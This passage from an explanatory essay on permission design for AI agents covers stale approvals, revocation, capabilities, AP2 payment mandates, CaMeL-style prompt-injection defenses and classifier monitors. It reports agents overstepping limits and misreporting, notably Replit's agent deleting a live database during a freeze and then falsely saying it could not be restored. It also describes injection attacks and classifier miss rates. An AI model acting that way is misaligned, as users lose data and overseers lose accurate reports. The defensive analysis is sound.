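
Jiang and colleagues then added software that monitored the page while the model was planning and canceled the action if anything relevant changed. They tried it on one of the ten agents, which had failed all 14 cases. With the extra check, the agent passed every case in all ten attempts. Warning the model about page updates made no measurable difference.

A gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the final check and the click because browsers have no general way to freeze a page. The check can also cancel actions unnecessarily, such as when a harmless advertisement changes.

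Some software, such as a database, can check a condition and make a change in one indivisible step, so nothing can alter the record in between. Missile crews have no equivalent, because they can't stop other ships from moving while the seeker searches.

### Matching versions or checking conditions

A common way to detect changes is to give each file or record a version number that goes up whenever anyone edits it. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes such a system for agents that share files. Before changing a file, an agent must declare which version it read. If another agent has edited the file since then, the system rejects the change and shows what is different.

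Many changes made after approval don't matter. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of checking 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone access. While each operation was pending, another program changed something, which sometimes made the operation unsafe. With no check, 45.5 percent of the operations in the main test had unsafe results.

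Requiring versions to match prevented all the unsafe results, but it blocked 80 percent of the operations that were still safe after a harmless change. Checking the relevant conditions directly, such as whether anything still used the file, prevented the unsafe results without blocking any safe operations.

The condition check worked only for conditions that somebody had written down. Zheng and colleagues tested five other dangers, and the check missed them all, including an approval that had expired before the agent granted access. Checking that the versions matched caught three. It missed the other two because they changed separate records. In one, a new job started using a file that the agent was about to delete, but the file's own version number stayed the same.

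The version number also has to come from a reliable source. When the models reported which version they had read, they sometimes gave the wrong number, and 4.9 percent of all decisions led to unsafe changes, compared with none when ordinary software recorded the version.

An agent may retry a blocked action. In test cases where retrying was never safe, agents retried 48.2 percent of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the record. They retried 1.6 percent of the time when told which condition had failed and what its current value was. The tests used small open models, so larger ones may respond differently.

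### Letting approvals expire

An expiry time limits how old an approval can be when an agent uses it. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that an access token may still work after the task is finished, or may run out halfway through. People who are asked to renew their approval too often get tired of it and may choose a broad "remember my approval" option.

A fixed expiry time also ignores how fast the situation is changing. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, calculated a separate lifetime for each approval. They studied systems that adjust themselves, such as a wireless sensor network, where a language model can approve or reject each adjustment. Up to a maximum, an approval's lifetime is:

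lifetime = safety margin ÷ recent rate of change

Suppose the network may lose at most 10 percent of its messages. It is losing 6 percent now, and that figure has recently changed by about 1 percentage point per step, so an approval lasts four steps. The same calculation, safety margin divided by rate of change, gives the position report in the missile example its limit of two and a half minutes. There, the margin is the allowed radius minus the position error, and the rate is the ship's speed.

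Shraga and colleagues tested this in five simulated systems. Without expiry times, between 3.4 and 24.7 percent of approvals that were correct when given had become wrong eight steps later. With expiry times, the range was 0 to 1.8 percent. An exact checker gave the approvals, so the results don't include a language model's mistakes. A lower rate can come partly from rejecting more actions, including good ones. A ship's top speed limits how far it can move in a given time, but message losses can jump suddenly, so an approval may become wrong before it expires.

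### Revoking an approval

Permission can change while the object stays the same. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives an example in which an agent prepares to release software and the owner then withdraws approval. The software hasn't changed, so a version check passes and the release goes ahead without permission.

Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 tasks, partway through withdrawing the approval or changing something it depended on. The instructions told each model to act only while the approval and its conditions still held. In some runs the model got no signal of the change, while in others it got a notice or had a tool to check the current status. The table shows how often each model completed the task without valid permission.

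| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| **Claude Sonnet 5.5** | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| **Claude Fable 5** | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some of the requests. The "no signal" results partly reflect the test's design, since the models had no way to discover some of the changes. The status tool results are more worrying because only GPT-5.6 Sol usually checked whether it still had permission, doing so in 34 of its 36 runs.

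The permission check is more reliable when the service that makes the change does it in the same step. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, this stopped every unauthorized change, whatever the model tried to do. If a different service handles approvals, it can issue a single-use permission for one exact action, with a short expiry time. However, that permission can still work until it expires, even if the owner withdraws the original approval.

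Deployed products have had similar problems. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, an approval remained in force after something relevant had changed. For example, after a user approved a script, OpenClaw would still run it even if somebody had since rewritten it. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval had never covered.

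Revocation is harder when an agent has already passed work on. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an agent that puts a request in another service's queue. Its owner cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees the program shut down, but the other service can still carry out the request. In their tests, neither canceling the task nor revoking the authority at its source stopped an action that was already scheduled. The action stopped only when the receiving service also refused work that relied on the old authority. If their system can't confirm that every such path is closed, it reports the result as "indeterminate" instead of assuming success.

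Revoking a token is more like the air-defense order "cease engagement" than "hold fire," because it doesn't stop what is already in flight. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* explains that stopping a submitted request requires coordination with the service carrying it out. Revocation can block another attempt, but it doesn't show whether the original request went through. It also can't retrieve information the agent has already sent to someone.

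## Agent permissions tied to a named object or exact action

A narrower permission leaves less to revoke. If a principal authorizes an agent to delete one file, the agent can delete only that file, even if the permission is left in place afterward. Some designs for AI agents therefore fix the object before the agent acts, which makes them the closest software counterpart to a Javelin gunner locking onto a tank before launch. They draw on an idea from computer security that is decades older than language models.

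### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute. They could also name a file for the compiler to write debugging notes to. The compiler kept statistics about its own use in a file in a company directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

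Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write the debugging notes there. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write to that file, found that it did, and let the notes overwrite the billing records.

The customer had no permission to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from both the customer and Tymshare and could not indicate which it was using for a particular write.

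Checking for suspicious file names wouldn't have solved the problem, because customers had good reasons to send notes to other directories and the billing file wasn't the only sensitive one. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to declare whose authority it was using, but some programs needed more than two sources of authority.

Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of typing its name. Customers have no capability for the billing file, so they couldn't pass one on. The compiler would use a separate capability to record its statistics.

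*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) proves that capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary access control and gives the first formal definition, for programming languages, of what it means to be free of confused-deputy attacks. Even with capabilities, a compiler with a bug could still mistakenly write a customer's notes over its own statistics.

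The GitHub assistant that reportedly published its user's private repositories was also a confused deputy, since it followed a stranger's instruction using the permissions of the user's token. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a security company's blog post, predicts that AI agents will multiply such deputies "at superhuman rates" and recommends capabilities. Agents are also easier to confuse than Hardy's compiler. The compiler's customer had to type the right file name in the right place, whereas an agent may treat a sentence in any document it reads as an instruction.

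### Choosing a file as permission to use it

A file picker, the window where a person browses for a file and clicks on it, can work like a capability. Ka-Ping Yee explains in *Aligning Security and Usability* (2004) that the usual picker gives the program only the file's name. The program then opens the file using its standing permission to open anything the user can. Yee proposes that programs start with no access to the user's documents, and that the picker give the program a handle that opens only the chosen file. The user would still choose files in exactly the same way.

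Yee calls this security by designation. Under the alternative, security by admonition, the system warns people or asks for confirmation when a program tries something risky. Yee prefers designation because the person who starts an action knows why it needs permission. When a program requests permission, the person may not know why, and people who are asked often learn to dismiss the requests.

Web browsers already handle uploads this way. A website can't read a visitor's disk, but it can show a button for choosing a file and receive the file the visitor picks. O'Callahan (2011), a browser developer, calls the button an accidental invention of implicit permission. Chromium's *You Probably Don't Need a Permission Prompt*, guidance for developers of the software behind Chrome, suggests letting users select a device or other item instead of showing some permission prompts.

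Pointing at an object doesn't always determine what will happen to it. In Yee's example, double-clicking an email attachment opens it if it is a document but runs it if it is a program, so people who only meant to read an attachment have run worms. Some programs also need more files than a user could point at one by one. A search tool has to read the whole disk, and Yee suggests users grant this access by installing the tool in a special folder.

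Both problems affect AI agents. When a user attaches a file to a chat, the software could give the agent a handle for that file alone. If the user instead types "delete the old budget", the software has no specific file to make a handle for. The model has to work out which file the user means, then use a general permission to delete the one it chooses.

### Approving each tool call

Coding agents can make up for this by showing the user the exact call the model has produced. In an example from Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the prompt in manual mode shows the command `npm test` with the description "Run the test suite." The user can run it once, run it and stop being asked about similar commands, switch to a mode in which a classifier reviews actions, or refuse.

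Claude Code enforces the decision on whether a tool call is allowed, so the model can't grant itself permission. A guide to Anthropic's agent toolkit describes a fixed order of checks for every call. A customer can add a script that approves calls automatically, but the script can't override a rule that forbids the call.

The narrowest choice in Claude Code is to run a command once. Choosing not to be asked again creates a rule that allows `npm test` followed by anything, which is a descriptive permission. Users can also attach a comment to a "yes," but Claude Code runs the command before it passes the comment to the model, so approving a deletion and adding "but keep the newest file" doesn't protect that file.

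Approving the exact text of a command doesn't always determine what the command will act on, either. `rm budget.xlsx` names the file to delete, but `find build -type f -delete`, a command in Anthropic's documentation, deletes every file that is in the folder `build` when it runs. A user who approves that command word for word is still giving a descriptive permission. `npm test` also runs whatever test script the project currently contains, and a web address can redirect to a different site.

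OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, used to have a setting called "untrusted" that asked before every command that could change something. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed it on August 20, 2026, and that sessions that still request it now stop with an error. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a less demanding arrangement, in which Codex works freely inside a restricted area and asks before leaving it. Codex also asks before calling a connected tool that labels itself destructive, but a tool that deletes records without that label might not trigger the question.

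### Signing for one shopping cart

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of technical rules for purchases by AI agents, and Google runs its public code repository. According to AP2's website, standardization will continue at FIDO, an industry group that develops authentication standards.

When a user asks an agent to buy running shoes under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent can search shops and fill a cart, and the merchant then signs a record of the cart. A separate screen, called a trusted surface, shows the user the purchase and asks for consent. No language model may control this screen, because a compromised agent could otherwise display one cart and submit another.

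In AP2's *Flow Examples*, after the user confirms, for instance with a fingerprint, the trusted surface signs one authorization for the checkout and another for the payment. AP2 previously called the checkout authorization the Cart Mandate.

Both authorizations contain a hash, which is a short code calculated from the contents of the merchant's record. Changing the shoe size or the price would produce a different code. Before taking payment, the merchant checks the code and compares the authorization with the current cart, and the payment processor checks that the payment belongs to the same checkout. If the agent swaps the shoes for a gift card after the user signs, the merchant must reject the purchase. A missile's check is less exact because its seeker can only compare what it detects with a stored pattern.

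The signature proves that somebody authorized this cart, but the cart may still be a bad choice. A misleading web page could steer the agent toward an overpriced pair of shoes before the user sees anything, and AP2's rules don't cover the search for products. In one version of the protocol, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key, so the merchant has to trust that company's claim that the user agreed.

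AP2's specification also acknowledges that an ordinary online checkout can often do the same job when the user is there to approve the cart. The protocol adds more when the user is away and has signed only limits on what the agent may buy.

### Plans written before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, a system Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, fixes an agent's steps in advance. It defends against prompt injection, in which an agent reads text that contains instructions and follows them as if they came from its user.

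Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates CaMeL with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting. One language model sees only this request and writes a short program to fetch the email, extract Bob's address and send the reminder there. Ordinary software runs the program, and a second model, which can't use any tools, extracts the address from the email.

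Suppose the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's entire inbox to a stranger. The program has no step for forwarding the inbox, and the model that reads the email can't add one.

The email could still trick that model into returning the wrong address for Bob. Willison's earlier design, which also used two models, had this weakness. CaMeL records that the address came from an email and applies a policy before sending anything. The policy might allow known addresses and require the user's approval for others. Somebody has to write and maintain these policies. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) expect this to become difficult in organizations with hundreds of tools.

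CaMeL therefore fixes the steps before the agent starts but may find some of the objects during the run. In this example, the permission to send a reminder covers whatever acceptable address the email gives for Bob. This is closer to a LOAL missile with a programmed flight path than to a Javelin, because the route is fixed but the seeker still has to find the target. If the user had typed Bob's address into the request, the program could have fixed the recipient as well.

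A fixed plan can also give away information when the task requires it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) offers a way to judge such plans. It counts an agent as secure if an injection doesn't let an attacker learn anything about the user's data that the attacker couldn't have learned through the task anyway.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model never sees the screen, so its plan has to cover many situations in advance, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four for CaMeL's plans in an older test, and roughly half of each plan never ran. The system kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models working without this protection.

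Foerster and colleagues also found a way to attack it without changing the plan. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. The agent took only steps the planner had written, but it applied this one to the wrong object.

### What a fixed plan can't do

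Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL originally completed 67 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 everyday tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel. *SecureClaw* (2026) retested CaMeL on AgentDojo, and *Trident* (2026) retested it on both AgentDojo and a new benchmark called ReplanInject. The table shows how many tasks CaMeL completed without attacks, and how many attacks succeeded in separate runs.

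| Retest | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **SecureClaw, AgentDojo** | 30% | 0 |
| **Trident, AgentDojo, GPT-4.1** | 42% | 0 |
| **Trident, AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 46% | 0 |
| **Trident, ReplanInject, GPT-4.1** | 7% | 0 |
| **Trident, ReplanInject, Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 9% | 0 |

The setups differed, so the lower AgentDojo scores don't show that CaMeL got worse. Trident's tests also deliberately used older models because newer ones resist many of these attacks even without a defense.

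The drop on ReplanInject is more informative because 43 of its 45 tasks require the agent to decide what to do from something it reads, compared with only 20 of AgentDojo's 97. In one example, a user's manager forwards an email from a caterer, and the user tells the agent to take care of the caterer's request. The caterer might want a payment, a reply or both, so a planner that hasn't read the email can't write the program.

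With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed 116 of 1,215 ReplanInject runs, including those under attack. In 574 runs, its policy blocked a call because it depended on untrusted text, even though the call contained nothing from an attacker. In another 377, the model that reads untrusted text failed to extract what the program needed.

*PlanGuard* (2026), which describes another system with an isolated planner, gives a simpler example: "Pay the bill in the email." The planner can tell that a payment is appropriate, but it can't check the amount or the recipient.

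*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extended CaMeL to agents that pass work to one another. Protecting each agent separately substantially reduced the number of completed tasks, and protecting the whole group generally reduced it a little further.

This loss of flexibility is partly deliberate. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) quotes a paper by 11 researchers whose designs "explicitly prevent" agents from solving arbitrary tasks. An agent that followed any instruction in an email would also follow instructions from an attacker.

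Trident's own system recovers some of the lost tasks by leaving blanks in the rules. Before anyone reads the caterer's email, the system prepares a rule allowing one payment of up to $5,000 to a vendor on file. A model without tools then reads the email and reports which of three vendors sent it, and the company's records supply the account number. A malicious email could still get the wrong vendor paid or inflate the amount up to the cap. But the system would block a payment to an account that isn't on file, and the user would not have the option to approve it.

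Trident also measures how much the email can influence the plan. A yes-or-no answer carries 1 bit, and a choice among three vendors carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The two answers have 2 × 3 = 6 possible combinations. In general, if the planner receives at most *b* bits that an attacker could influence, the attacker can choose among at most 2<sup>*b*</sup> courses of action.

That limit can be very loose. Typical ReplanInject runs used 19 to 26 bits for answers and another 5 to 10 for signals such as whether a step had failed. With 24 bits, almost 17 million courses of action are possible. In the main tests, the limits were too high to stop anything, so the protection came from the rules, the hidden text and the user's approvals.

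Trident completed 54 to 74 percent of ReplanInject tasks under attack, depending on the model. No attack succeeded when a simulated user rejected every request that showed the attacker's call, and at most 4.8 percent succeeded when the user approved everything. Trident completed only 22 to 41 percent of tasks where the email determined which actions to take. For requests like "do what this email says," 14 to 28 percent of attacks succeeded if the user approved everything, because the attacker's instructions looked just like the ones the user had asked the agent to follow.

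### Searching first, then freezing a list

An agent can handle some of these tasks by finding the objects first and asking before it changes anything. Suppose the user asks it to delete the files the team no longer needs. The agent searches with read-only access, as Codex can, and proposes a list of 200 files. Ordinary software records the identity and version of each file and shows the list to the user, who removes 12. The software then lets the agent delete the remaining 188 and blocks all other deletions.

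The user described what to delete, but the permission covers only the objects named in the list. The extent to which the user chose those objects depends on how carefully they read it. The same method would improve approval of `find build -type f -delete`, since the software could show the user the files in `build` and then allow the agent to delete only those.

In AP2's shopping cart, the agent also searches before the user signs. Trident freezes individual calls, and the user can inspect a call's full contents before approving it. Each approval works once, so the system asks again if the agent repeats the call.

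Approving a list of tasks together means fewer interruptions for the user. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmless email that contains ten tasks for an agent. The paper's system, Prudentia, can ask the user to endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. On the AgentDojo benchmark, Prudentia reduced human interventions by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with an earlier system.

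But endorsing an email leaves the agent more discretion than freezing a list does. If one of the ten tasks is "clear out the shared folder," the agent still decides which files to delete. The user could instead approve a list of the exact calls in one step. That would also determine which files the agent deletes, but the list would take longer to read.

Searching first also has risks. The agent may need to read far more than it will change, and a malicious document could cause it to send private information elsewhere. Codex reduces this danger by turning off network access by default. A document could also mislead the agent into listing a useful file as obsolete. If the agent overlooks an obsolete file, the user keeps something unnecessary, but overlooking a customer who needs a safety warning could be serious.

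For some tasks, the complete list isn't known before the work starts. An agent fixing broken code may change one file, run the tests and only then discover which file to change next. Freezing a list at every stage would bring back the interruptions. In Trident's tests, the system completed 48 to 59 percent of attacked ReplanInject tasks with no more than one approval, compared with 54 to 74 percent with no limit on approvals. Each approval covered a single call, so approving several calls together might narrow the gap.

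An AP2 agent can also shop alone within the user's limits without the user first approving a specific cart. If the merchant can't confirm that a cart fits those limits, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the final cart.

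## Agent permissions tied to a description or a boundary

A shopper who lets an agent buy something unsupervised has to decide in advance which purchases would be acceptable. Many other tasks also need limits set in advance, because nobody can point to the objects at the start. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to delete the company's abandoned test buckets (containers for cloud storage). The company has thousands of buckets and no list of the abandoned ones. The agent has to find them, so the limits have to work for buckets the engineer has never looked at.

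### Scopes on an access token

Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without sharing a password. The program asks for scopes, which are labels for kinds of access, such as `files:read`. An authorization server shows the request to the user and, if the user agrees, issues an access token with those scopes. The program sends the token with every request, and the service checks it before acting on the request.

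The Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI agents to tools, uses OAuth for tools that agents reach over the web. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a tool server to reject a token that has expired or belongs to a different server. If the token is valid but lacks a scope the call needs, the server should refuse the call and name the missing scope. The agent's software can then ask the user for a new token.

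The model's output can't change the result of this check. But a scope usually describes a kind of action, not a particular object, so a scope called `storage:delete` might let the agent delete any bucket the engineer could delete, abandoned or not.

Scopes can also accumulate. When an agent needs a new scope, its software should request all the earlier scopes again along with it, so that the agent doesn't lose access it still needs. An agent that needed to delete one file at noon may therefore still be able to delete files in the evening. *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 2026) proposes requesting all the scopes for a workflow at once, which would mean fewer interruptions. But the agent could then already have permission to delete files while it is still reading documents that strangers wrote.

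### Requests with more detail

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) extends OAuth because scope labels are too coarse for a request such as paying 45 euros to a particular merchant. It replaces the label with a structured record, which for a payment can include the amount, the currency and the recipient's account number. The authorization server uses the record to ask for the user's consent, and the service that makes the payment helps enforce the record's terms.

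The same format can express permission for a named resource or for any resource that fits a description. One optional field identifies a specific resource, so the engineer could authorize deleting a single bucket. Other fields give locations, types of data and actions. If the engineer fills in only a location and the action "delete," the permission covers every bucket there.

Each record in a request covers every combination of the values in its fields, which can make the request broader than it looks. In an example from Lodderstedt and colleagues, a program asks to read and change contacts and photos. Two actions and two types of data make four permissions, including permission to change the contacts. A program that only needs to read contacts and change photos should send two records.

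Each service defines its own types of record, and the standard has no general way to tell whether one request is broader than another. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, points out that the standard also gives programs no way to look up what a type of record contains, so they depend on prior arrangements. A bank and a few partners can manage this, but it is harder for an agent that connects to a tool for the first time.

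### Purchases within signed limits

The payment protocol AP2 also lets a user sign limits on a purchase and then leave. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user telling an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The agent first repeats back what it is supposed to buy. The user confirms this on the trusted surface and signs two "open" mandates, one with limits on the cart and one with limits on the payment.

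When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs a "closed" mandate for that exact cart and sends it with the user's open one. The merchant checks the cart against the user's limits. The company that supplies the payment credential checks the amount and the recipient before releasing the credential. AP2 requires deterministic code to do these checks, even if a company uses a language model for the rest of its work.

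In the sample purchase in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the user allows the agent to spend up to $200 at one merchant, and the permission expires after an hour. Thirteen seconds after the user's mandate, the agent signs for a $199 pair of sneakers. The matching limits on the cart allow only one model of shoe in one size, so the agent decides little besides the price and the timing.

A cart limit can also allow alternatives. In another of AP2's examples, the user accepts either red or blue shoes, plus a pair of socks. The merchant must reject a cart with both pairs of shoes, or with shoes and no socks.

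Some wishes are harder to turn into limits. AP2 mentions a user who wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can check the price, but AP2's two types of cart limit cover only merchants and listed items. The agent has to interpret "near the main stage" unless somebody lists the acceptable seats or defines a new type of limit.

A price cap also applies to each purchase separately. If the user allows a monthly purchase of up to $100 for a year, the total could reach $1,200. AP2 has a separate budget limit for this, which requires somebody to keep a running total. The documentation defines the price cap as a whole number of cents, but one example gives it as 100.50, apparently meaning dollars.

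### Sandboxes and allowlists

A sandbox restricts which files and network addresses an agent can reach, whatever command it uses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but hard to maintain. Somebody has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation.

A sandbox on the engineer's laptop wouldn't protect the buckets if the agent could still send requests to the cloud provider. The engineer would also need a credential that works only in the company's test account, so that the provider refuses to delete anything in production. Inside the test account, the agent could still delete a colleague's running experiment. Like the edges of a kill box, the boundary limits where the agent can act but doesn't ensure that it picks the right objects there.

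An allowlist names the tools or commands that an agent may use without asking, and software checks each call against the list before running it. This works well for a narrow rule, such as one that allows a code formatter. But under a rule that allows any Python command, the agent could write and run a program that deletes every storage bucket it can reach.

Many users have written rules like that. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5 percent of active command-line users had created an allow-rule for shell commands by June 2026. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad a permission. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks turned off.

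### Rules about tools and their parameters

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks the parameters of each tool call as well as the tool's name. It uses ordinary software to compare every call with a list of rules and block any call that no rule allows. A rule for the storage task might allow deletion only if the bucket's name starts with "test-".

Writing such rules by hand for every task would be tedious, so a language model writes them from the user's request and updates them as the agent learns more. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to do what Alice requested in an email. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for recent messages to be summarized and the summary posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model then proposes new rules for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has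 looked up the account, the model narrows the Slack rule to that account.

One of the recent messages contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. It might trick the model into proposing a rule that allows this. Before any update takes effect, Progent uses a solver, a program that tests logical conditions, to check whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones didn't. If they would, the update needs approval. Progent applies narrower rules automatically.

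Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on the ASB benchmark. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. With a simpler defense that filtered tools by name and ignored their parameters, more attacks succeeded and agents completed fewer tasks. This is some evidence that a scope such as `storage:delete` is too coarse for an agent.

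In these main tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The low attack rates therefore came from the rules the model wrote, not from anyone refusing to expand them. When a person reviewed the rules and each expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6 percent of updates needed a decision, so such review may be practical.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) is less confident. It warns that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand, and that using a model to update the rules adds a new weakness. It recommends having a separate model evaluate the updates. The solver removes part of this danger, because a manipulated model can't expand the rules unnoticed. But a user can still approve a bad expansion, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge.

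Both benchmarks measure attacks, but an honest mistake may be the greater risk for the engineer with the abandoned storage. If a live bucket is named "test-results," it satisfies the rule, and Progent lets the agent delete it.

### A classifier that reads the request

Claude Code's auto mode tries to judge whether an action is within what the user asked for. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without further checks. A classifier, itself a language model, decides whether to allow most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests. In Anthropic's original design, the classifier first gives a quick yes or no, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged.

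The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This keeps the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, and keeps malicious text in tool results from reaching the classifier. However, the classifier may not be able to tell where an object came from. If an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

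Anthropic gives two examples from its incident log that resemble the storage task. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches," which are separate lines of development in a code project. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only local copies. Another user said "cancel my job," and the agent picked the job with the most similar name. Auto mode is supposed to block both actions because the agent chose which branches or job to act on when the user had authorized only a goal.

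The default rules also block mass deletion of cloud storage. An agent asked to delete abandoned buckets would probably have to name specific ones for the engineer to approve.

Tests of the classifier have produced very different error rates:

| Test | Dangerous actions it let through |
|---|---|
| **52 real actions that went beyond the user's request** | 17% |
| **1,000 artificial attempts to leak data** | 5.7% |
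| **1,053 dangerous commands planted in a user study** | 11% |
| **Apollo Research's artificial attacks, after improvements** | 7% |
| **128 ambiguous requests to manage computer systems** | 81% |

The first row is the closest to the storage task, because those agents were trying to help and went too far. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user's request to "clean up" some proposed changes didn't clearly authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. The classifier mistakenly blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

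In the user study, paid testers caught only 13.6 percent of the same planted commands, which appeared to them as ordinary approval prompts. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work.

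Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic had never seen some of those attacks.

The 81 percent comes from an independent test described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The test used deliberately ambiguous requests, and many of the risky actions were file edits that never reached the classifier, so the figure reflects gaps in what auto mode checks as well as the classifier's mistakes. The figure also appears to predate the improvements that followed Apollo's attacks.

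Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### The database freeze at Replit

A limit can also exist only as an instruction to the agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing. According to Fortune (2025), the agent still deleted the app's live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

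SaaStr's own account mentions eleven warnings in capital letters. But the agent had direct access to the production database, which it also used for development, and nothing in Replit's software could enforce a freeze. After deleting the records, the agent falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, which he then recovered manually. Since the agent was wrong about that, its later explanations of why it had deleted the records aren't reliable evidence either.

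Replit responded by separating the development and production databases. Replit's *Development and production databases* explains that the agent can now read production data through a read-only copy but can't change the production database. Even if a user forgets to mention a freeze, or the agent ignores one, the agent's command to delete production data will fail.

The agent can still change the production database indirectly. If it removes a column from a table in the development database, Replit makes the same change in production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could destroy data and waits for the user's approval. The limit now applies at the publishing step instead of in the agent's instructions, but it still depends on a person reading the warning.

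Directive 3000.09 also relies on instructions, but these are procedures for the people who fire LOAL munitions. The crew checks the age of the position report and decides whether to fire, so the missile never has to interpret anything. Lemkin gave his instructions to the agent. He would have come closer to the crew's procedure by disconnecting the production database before starting the agent.

Software can be stricter than the crew's procedures. For example, a cloud provider can refuse every request to delete a production bucket if someone has set the permissions correctly.

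### Deleting 200 buckets

Suppose the engineer's agent finds 200 buckets that it classifies as abandoned. Each has a 0.5 percent chance of being one that somebody still needs, and the mistakes are independent. If *p* is the chance of a mistake and *n* is the number of deletions, the chance of at least one mistake is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

An agent that is right 99.5 percent of the time has about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.995<sup>200</sup>) of deleting at least one thing it shouldn't in 200 deletions. If software stops the agent after 20 deletions, the chance falls to about 10 percent.

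The cap works by leaving 180 buckets in place. If the engineer restarts the agent nine times without checking anything, the chance of a mistake returns to 63 percent. The pauses help only if someone uses them to check for mistakes, for instance by asking whether anyone is missing data.

A narrower description makes each deletion less risky. The engineer could limit the task to buckets in the test account that are labeled "temporary" and that nobody has opened for 90 days. Suppose this cuts the chance of a mistake to 0.1 percent per bucket, and only 150 of the 200 buckets qualify. The chance of at least one mistake is then about 14 percent. The company keeps paying for the other 50 until somebody deals with them.

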